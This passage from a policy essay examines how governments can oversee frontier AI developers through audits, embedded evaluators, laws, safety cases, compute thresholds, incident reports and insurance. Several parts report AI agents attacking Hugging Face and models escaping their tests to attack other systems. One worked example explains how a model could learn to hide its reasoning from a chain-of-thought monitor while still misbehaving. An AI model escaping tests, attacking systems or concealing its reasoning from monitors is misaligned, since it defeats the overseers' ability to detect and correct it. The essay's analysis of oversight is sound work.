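They also had far too much to read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, which average about three-quarters of a word. If the average transcript was two million tokens, the 1,300 transcripts contained nearly two billion words, which would take one person 65 years to read at 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It made mistakes that they sometimes took a while to notice, and it often accepted the agents' accounts of events. METR saw no sign that the model had lied, but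 was not confident that it could detect a lie.

METR took no fee but used free computing credits from OpenAI worth about $400,000, which is within Brundage and colleagues' estimate for an entire AAL-1 audit. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. METR's private version contained over 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except for removals noted in the report.

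Auditors who take no money can still be influenced by wanting future invitations. In a footnote, the investigators admit that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in. They say this affected their judgement calls about drafting and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions.

The investigation produced good evidence about what the agents did in one week, and the public learned much more from it than it would have from OpenAI alone. But it produced almost no evidence about whether OpenAI had fixed the problem, which is probably the first thing a regulator would want to know.

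### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access similar to that of the companies' own risk teams. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

Anthropic was the first AI company to give an outside evaluator, METR, employee-level access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October that six METR employees had Anthropic laptops, office space and access to internal systems. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may dispute a redaction in public as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

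Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for evaluators, with METR alone at the top. SecureBio, a non-profit that is reviewing what Anthropic says about biological and chemical weapons, is in the bottom tier. It gets narrower access than METR and needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Six people from Apollo will spend four months investigating whether a model could secretly work against its developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi praised the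 choice of evaluators but argued that these terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

Close access helps auditors find faults. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents, and had found several new weaknesses. They probably could not have done this from outside the company.

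Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to bank regulators' practice of stationing examiners at the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The daily work may be similar, but bank examiners work for the state, and the bank can't choose or dismiss them.

Critics also worry that auditors will befriend the employees they work with. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that embedding auditors alongside employees was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". The factory audits studied by Short and colleagues partly support her, since auditors who had visited a factory before reported fewer violations. Chiodo shares her concern but says auditors need access to people more than to documents. A company could change its evaluators every year or two to limit friendships, as the NRC moves its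 resident inspectors, but each new team would have to learn the company's systems.

Embedding may also affect the models' behaviour. Transluce found that models gave somewhat more cautious answers when there were signs that the user worked for an AI company. The effect was small on average, but an evaluator who works from a company account should still repeat some tests as an ordinary customer.

### Laws, promises and an industry regulator

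California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state. They must disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a model, but they don't have to hire any. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law as trusting companies to design their own precautions while giving public bodies ways to check their claims. For now, California relies more on trusting companies than on checking their claims, and the paper says the state needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

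Two other Californian measures concern the auditors themselves. Under SB 813, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart, the state will soon designate and oversee independent organisations that verify AI risks. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have AI auditors enrol with a state agency and let people report auditors' misconduct. A register would help the state identify auditors, but it wouldn't show whether their work is good.

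Illinois's SB 315 goes further and will soon require frontier developers to hire independent auditors. Because the developer hires the auditor, the auditor has a commercial reason to keep its client happy, as in Gujarat before the reform. Khan raises another problem with the similar annual audit in OpenAI's framework. The audit would test whether a company followed its own safety framework, so a company that promised very little could pass easily. It would not test whether the company's public report was complete or its redactions reasonable.

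Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI agreed to less when they signed the White House accord of September 2026. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* quotes the text as encouraging companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is voluntary, and the companies choose their own partners. But OpenAI presented its November agreements as a way to meet its commitments under the accord, so the accord may have had some influence.

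Congress is considering several proposals but has not passed a law requiring audits. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, part of the debate about a national framework. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, who co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, wants to require companies to report incidents like the one at OpenAI. He has also asked to co-sponsor the AI Kill Switch Act, which The Indian Express describes as a bipartisan proposal for independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models. Khan warns that if Congress overrides state laws before federal standards and qualified assessors exist, companies could face neither state laws nor federal standards for several years.

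Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that writes rules for American stockbrokers, examines them and can fine or expel them. The brokers fund it through fees. Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the proposal, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told President Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea.

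A body like this could pay market salaries and spread the cost across the industry. No single developer could dismiss it, so it would be more independent than an auditor with one client. But five or so companies would provide its money and probably much of its staff, whereas FINRA has thousands of member firms. Ramzanali and Lenhart add that FINRA works only because it enforces laws passed by Congress and the SEC supervises it. They cite the campaign group Better Markets, which thinks FINRA has policed brokers poorly even under that supervision. An AI version without a public supervisor would probably do worse.

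The table compares who would control the auditor under these arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Public supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR, with free computing from developers | None |
| Faculty, part of Accenture, at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | None |
| White House accord | The company | Left open | None with legal force |
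| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer | The state requires the audit |
| California SB 813 | Limited to bodies the state designates | Probably the developer | The state oversees the auditors |
| FINRA-style body | The body itself | Its member companies | A federal agency, if Congress copies the whole model |

### What auditors need from developers

Direct payment is the easiest form of dependence to see. Anthropic is paying Accenture, whose AI business Faculty will do the work. Anthropic and Accenture already had a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argues in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. That seems a sensible minimum, because Accenture could lose far more than an audit fee by upsetting Anthropic.

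METR avoids this problem. Its *Featured Research* page states that it accepts no compensation for evaluating models, though companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and computing credits. Relying on donated credits still leaves METR partly dependent on those companies. Not paying for the credits also made METR slower to notice a theft. METR (2026) disclosed that a thief had stolen one of its access keys in March and used about $600,000 of credits over three weeks.

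That theft involved only public models. But in May, METR accidentally exposed a database containing some sensitive results from private models while hackers were probing its systems. METR found no evidence that the hackers had reached this data, and it has since hired a head of security. Developers therefore have a real reason to limit what auditors take away. But a company can also cite security to avoid embarrassment, and outsiders will struggle to tell the difference.

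Auditors also need employees to speak candidly. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed it had dismissed them for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, and the public evidence doesn't settle it. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to talk. If he is right, an auditor working inside the company's offices could still miss what employees know.

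Experts also move between these organisations. Dean Ball, one of Brundage's co-authors, advised on the *Trust but Verify* report and now works at OpenAI. One of that report's writers has gone to Anthropic. Another has gone to California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53. That move gives the state some of the knowledge it needs. Few people in the field have no past or likely future connection with a developer, though none of this shows that anyone's judgement was biased.

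Private auditors have therefore supplied skill and access that most governments lack, but not much independence, because the developer can usually decide who comes in, what they may examine and how long they stay. A law could change that without making the auditors public employees. For example, a government could collect a fee from each developer, choose the auditor and guarantee access. Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the company to pay the auditor at AAL-3, but not at the two lower levels, which they think are achievable soon.

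### What a government would still have to know

A government that relies on private auditors needs a way to check their work. Suppose an audit includes 200 tests and the auditor got 10% of them wrong. If officials repeat 20 at random, they have roughly a 90% chance of finding at least one error. They would need access to the model and a few people who can run such tests, but not a team as large as the auditor's.

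Repeating an auditor's tests won't reveal a test the auditor should have run but didn't, or show whether a redaction hides a trade secret or a danger. Khan suggests that developers file a confidential, unredacted version of their transparency reports with a regulator, so that an official can check whether the public version is complete. That official would have to understand how companies train and test models.

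METR's report on OpenAI shows that some parts of an audit take more expertise to check than others. METR said it had not examined OpenAI's repairs, so any careful official could see that the report was no basis for declaring the company safe. It is harder to check the investigators' work where they used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts. To find out whether the model had misled them, an official would have to pick some transcripts, read them without its help and understand what the agents were doing.

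## Can rules reduce the expertise a regulator needs?

A government that can't hire enough experts can try to ask questions that take less expertise to answer. The prudent investment rule did this for utilities by replacing engineers' estimates of what a plant was worth with records of what it had cost. Safety regulators have no substitute that simple, but compliance with some kinds of rule is much easier to check than with others.

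### Design, performance and management

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sort rules by the stage of a firm's work that they control. Design rules, which they call technology-based, specify the equipment or methods a firm must use. Performance rules set a result and let the firm decide how to reach it. Management rules require a firm to study its own hazards, write a plan for controlling them and, usually, follow the plan.

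| Type of rule | Example | What an official can check easily | What takes expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Passenger trains must have automatic brakes | Whether a train has them | Deciding that these brakes are the right remedy |
| Performance | A chimney may emit only so much soot | The reading on an instrument | Choosing a measure and a limit that match the harm |
| Management | A meat plant must find and control its contamination hazards | Whether the plant has a plan and its records match it | Deciding whether the plan covers the hazards that matter |

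A government that uses design rules needs most of its experts while it is writing them. Design rules work well if firms are alike and their technology changes slowly, since one committee can then write a rule that inspectors apply everywhere for years. Performance rules work well if the government can measure the result cheaply. Coglianese and Lazer think the case for management rules is strongest when neither condition holds. Frontier AI seems to fit that description, because developers change their methods too often for a detailed design rule to last and nobody can measure the chance of a rare disaster in advance.

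American meat inspectors used to look at and smell carcasses, which doesn't reveal bacteria. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture told meat plants to list the hazards at every step, choose the points where they could control them, set a limit for each point and keep records. Suppose a plant's plan requires its ovens to reach 70°C. An inspector with no training in microbiology can see from the log that they reached only 66°C on Tuesday. But if the plan omits a dirty slicing machine further down the line, the meat can be unsafe even when the log shows that the plant met every limit.

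The department can also take samples of the meat, so it may catch problems the plan missed. It would have no similar check for a disaster that happens once in 30 years. Some management rules are weaker still. Massachusetts required firms that used large amounts of toxic chemicals to write plans for using less, but did not require them to carry out the plans. Coglianese and Nash conclude in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that such strategies can do some good but are unlikely to be reliable enough to serve as the main form of environmental protection.

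### Safety cases after Piper Alpha

The safety case is a demanding kind of management rule, because the firm must persuade the regulator that its precautions are good enough. Britain first formally introduced it for nuclear power in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Its use offshore followed the fire on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil and gas platform.

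On 6 July 1988, maintenance workers on the Piper Alpha oil platform removed a safety valve from a pump and covered the opening with a metal plate. The night shift did not know this and started the pump when another one failed. Gas liquids leaked out and exploded, and 167 people died. A government inspector had visited the platform the month before. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, found such inspections too superficial to be much use as a test of safety.

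Cullen's 1990 report recommended that operators set out their own safety case for each platform instead of just complying with detailed regulations. The government moved offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which also promoted oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). Under regulations made in 1992, an operator had to show that it had identified the hazards that could cause a major accident and reduced the risks as far as was reasonably practicable. It could not run a platform unless HSE had accepted its safety case.

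A safety case connects a claim to evidence through an argument. A simplified example might look like this:

- Claim: the crew can survive in the living quarters until help arrives.
- Argument: the walls will hold back a fire for two hours, and evacuation takes one.
- Evidence: furnace tests of the walls and timed evacuation drills.

An official with no engineering training can check that the drills took place and that one hour is less than two. A fire engineer would ask whether the furnace was as hot as a jet of burning gas. The engineer would also ask about smoke, which killed most of the people who died on Piper Alpha but is missing from the argument.

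Making the operator prove its case matters most when nobody is sure. An inspector who only suspected a danger would once have struggled to justify closing a platform, whereas HSE can now refuse a case because the operator has not shown enough. But this helps only if the reviewer can tell a sound case from one that is merely persuasive. Suppose 20 of every 100 systems are unsafe and every firm submits a persuasive case. A reviewer who finds the flaw in half of the unsafe systems, and approves everything else, will approve

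80 + 10 = 90 systems, of which 11% are unsafe.

A reviewer who finds nine out of ten flaws will approve 82, about 2% of which are unsafe. The burden of proof is the same in both cases.

Safety cases change the kind of expertise a regulator needs more than they reduce the amount. HSE did not have to design the right wall for every platform, but it needed people who could criticise whatever argument an operator made. Two operators might make quite different arguments, so a reviewer can't just reuse the last set of questions. No British platform has had a comparable fire since 1988, but such fires were rare before then too, so this is only modest evidence that safety cases work.

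### How the Nimrod's safety case failed

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, probably because fuel had reached a very hot air duct. All 14 people on board died. The Ministry of Defence and the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005, with the technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

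Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, examined that safety case in the Nimrod Review of 2009. He found that the people working on it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the job as paperwork. BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", and had not told its customer how many there were. QinetiQ supported the work without having read BAE Systems' reports.

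A clerk could have counted the open hazards in the Nimrod's safety case. Only an engineer could have connected the duct with places where fuel might leak, but all three organisations employed engineers. The safety case therefore failed because people had the technical knowledge but did not use it, and a state that hires more experts could repeat the mistake.

Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for documents that only confirm what their writers already believe. Haddon-Cave wanted to replace safety cases with "risk cases", which would direct attention to what could go wrong. According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected this idea.

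### OpenAI's proposal

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or release. In September 2026, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. In such a run, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. Ideally the documents would amount to safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that the documents can yet be as rigorous as safety cases for aviation or nuclear power.

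The guidelines cover containment, monitoring and incident investigation. They apply only to this stage of training, not to the use of a finished model inside or outside the company, as Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, several senior managers would review each case, and any of them could veto the run. The managers in charge of training would also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews.

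By 18 November OpenAI had introduced safety cases, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Several vetoes are better than one, and R101 might not have left if McWade had had a veto. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI or sits on its foundation's board. An offshore operator also reviews its own safety case, but must then send it to HSE.

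### Finding the flaws in an AI safety case

Outsiders have reviewed at least one AI safety case, in which Google DeepMind argued that a model was incapable of "scheming", meaning secretly working against its developers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how the reviewers first checked whether the argument was complete and logically valid. Two of them then took separate branches of the argument, looked for reasons to doubt each step (known as defeaters) and criticised each other's work. The reviewers found undefined terms, an incomplete main claim and unresolved defeaters.

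A careful lawyer who has never trained a model could find an undefined term, but other defeaters (reasons to doubt a claim) require more knowledge of AI. A worked example in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists some, such as that an AI system might act faster than its overseers can respond or use strategies no human would think of. It also notes that two claims in the case rest on the same indirect method of testing, so one fault in that method could undermine both.

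*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) recommends that a company's own team look for flaws in its safety argument first and outsiders do so afterwards, with the company revising the argument each time. For a safety case about cyberattacks, the team would need cybersecurity experts, safety engineers and specialists in frontier AI. Outsiders can help because they are less inclined to assume the system is safe.

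A government could recruit safety engineers from older industries. David Robinson, who left OpenAI in October after leading its work on safety transparency, wants AI companies to draw on nuclear and aviation experts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. Such experts might notice problems like one that Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety engineering, found in a published AI safety case. It claims that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, but supports the claim only with test results and doesn't argue why those results are enough. Feakins and colleagues also object that AI safety cases concentrate on tests of the finished model. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its makers took throughout its design, and a reviewer who sees only the final tests can't judge those decisions.

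One of the claims that Apollo Research is assessing at OpenAI, as listed by thezvi, shows what a safety engineer might still miss. The claim is that if a model tried to subvert its developers, they could detect the reasoning behind it. Models often write out their reasoning before they act, and a second AI system can monitor it. Suppose a company offers this evidence (the figures are invented):

- Engineers told the model to sabotage 200 test tasks, and the monitor caught 196 attempts.
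- The monitor found no sabotage in a million ordinary tasks.

A reviewer who knows statistics would ask about the four misses and about who chose the tasks. A good safety engineer would also notice that both results depend on one monitor. Someone who had trained models would ask whether the written reasoning had ever affected the model's score in training. If an automatic grader had marked the model down for suspicious reasoning, the model might have learned to leave that reasoning out and misbehave anyway. The million clean tasks would then prove very little, and the 200 tests would not reveal the problem, because the model was following instructions in them and had nothing to hide.

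Under OpenAI's guidelines, automatic graders should not see this reasoning, so an official who has read the guidelines could now ask the question too. Builders' knowledge can become a checklist that other people can use, but the checklist will contain only problems that somebody has already discovered. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi similarly doubts that completing OpenAI's whole list would add up to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. The official would also need someone to check the company's answer by going through the training code to find every grader that might have seen the reasoning.

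### Thresholds

Legislators often avoid technical questions by using a number to decide which firms a law covers. California's SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

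An accountant can check revenue. Computing takes slightly more work, but an official can estimate it from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. Suppose a company has 20,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, and it gets 40% of that speed in practice. It would reach California's threshold after

10²⁶ ÷ (20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days.

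Invoices for chips and electricity would show whether the company's account of the computing it used is roughly right, but not whether the model is dangerous. A smaller model trained with better methods could be more capable than a larger one, and a model can improve after training if its developer gives it better tools or more time to reason. A regulator can therefore use a computing threshold to decide where to look first, but someone has to raise or replace it as methods improve.

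OpenAI's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) calls for mandatory national regulation based on what a model can do. Such rules would match the risk better, but the regulator would need experts to measure a model's capabilities before it knew which rules applied.

OpenAI later suggested using perplexity, along with other tests, to set such limits. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text: a score of 10 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that the figures are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect the gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published figures for its own models, but it calculated them with internal code,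 so even outside experts can't verify them.

### Incident reports and whistleblowers

SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. Officials can check the date of a report and compare it with what a victim or a journalist says. Mitch and colleagues include incident reports in all three enforceable security schemes they outline for AI. But a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026) write in a New York Times investigation, *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, that models from Google, Meta and Anthropic had also escaped their tests and attacked other computer systems without the companies' knowledge.

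The number of incident reports is easy to misread. Suppose one company has 50 incidents and notices 20% of them, while another has 25 and notices 80%. The first reports 10 and the second reports 20, so the company with fewer incidents looks twice as dangerous. To interpret the reports, a regulator has to know how good each company's monitoring is. It also has to decide what counts as an incident, and thezvi would include attempts that the safeguards stopped.

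A whistleblower can tell a regulator what a company did not report. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees emailed executives to warn that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Frenkel and colleagues report that the executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. An official who did not know how to train a model could have understood those emails and asked OpenAI what monitoring it had, but would still have needed an expert to judge whether the monitoring was adequate.

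A law can protect people who report dangers, as SB 53 does, but it has to distinguish a warning from a leak. Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială* reports that OpenAI accused three researchers it dismissed in October of passing sensitive information to an outside review group, among others, without following the proper procedure. The researchers say they acted within their jobs. A tribunal could compare their messages with the company's rules, but it might need technical advice to tell whether the information was a trade secret or evidence of danger.

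Whistleblowers don't really reduce the expertise a regulator needs. They give the state temporary access to a builder's knowledge, but the state doesn't choose when, and the whistleblower takes some risk in providing it.

### Liability and insurance

A government could leave the company to judge the risk and make it pay for any harm. In principle, officials would then need no knowledge of the technology before an accident. Coglianese and Lazer note that liability alone is sometimes not enough to make firms behave as society would want, particularly over pollution. One reason is that a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $50 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most

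0.01 × $50 billion = $0.5 billion,

so it has a reason to spend only about a twentieth of what the risk would justify. thezvi makes a similar distinction between damage a developer could pay for and damage without limit. A court also has to work out what caused the harm, and it will usually hear rival experts on that, as the judges did in the telephone cases.

If the law requires insurance, an official can read the policy and check the sum insured and the exclusions. Like the insurers on Britain's Air Registration Board, the insurer has its own money at stake and so has a reason to hire people who understand the risk. The US Environmental Protection Agency has tried using insurers' engineers to audit chemical plants, according to Coglianese and Lazer. Relying on insurers works best when they have seen many similar accidents and can tell which precautions reduce claims. They have no such record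 for a catastrophe caused by AI. In the 1950s, private insurers would not cover the full risk of nuclear power, and in 1957 Congress limited the industry's liability. An official who can't judge the risk can't tell whether a premium is low because the company is safe or because the insurer has misunderstood the risk.

### AI tools for reviewers

AI can help a small team read a long safety case. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) tested language models as reviewers and found that they could detect and describe some problems, but they also made things up, and many of their comments were too general to be useful. The paper concluded that the models could not yet replace human reviewers. Models have improved a great deal since then, so a regulator shouldn't rely on that result without repeating the test.

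If a tool raises many objections to a safety argument, someone still has to decide which ones matter. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) uses 171 AI-generated objections to two industrial safety arguments, one for a car's cruise control and one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. Human reviewers scored the parts of each objection from 0 (missing or unsuitable) to 2 (specific and reasonable), and the aim is to automate that scoring. Even if that succeeds, an objection that scores well can still be wrong, and a short one can be enough to defeat the safety argument.

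An official without expert help could use AI to find missing documents, contradictory dates or a figure that changes between chapters, because anyone can confirm these by looking at the pages. The official could not safely use AI to decide that a case has no serious flaw. The best tool might also come from the company under review, as METR's did when it reviewed OpenAI, or make the same mistakes as the model it is used to judge.

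*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) argues that as automatic checking improves, people gain less from learning to check things themselves, so over time fewer may be able to do it when the tool fails or is unavailable. It suggests that a safety case that relies on human intervention should explain how the people involved will keep their skills. A regulator could apply this to its own staff by having them review some cases without AI and comparing the results, although the agency would have to pay for the extra time this takes.
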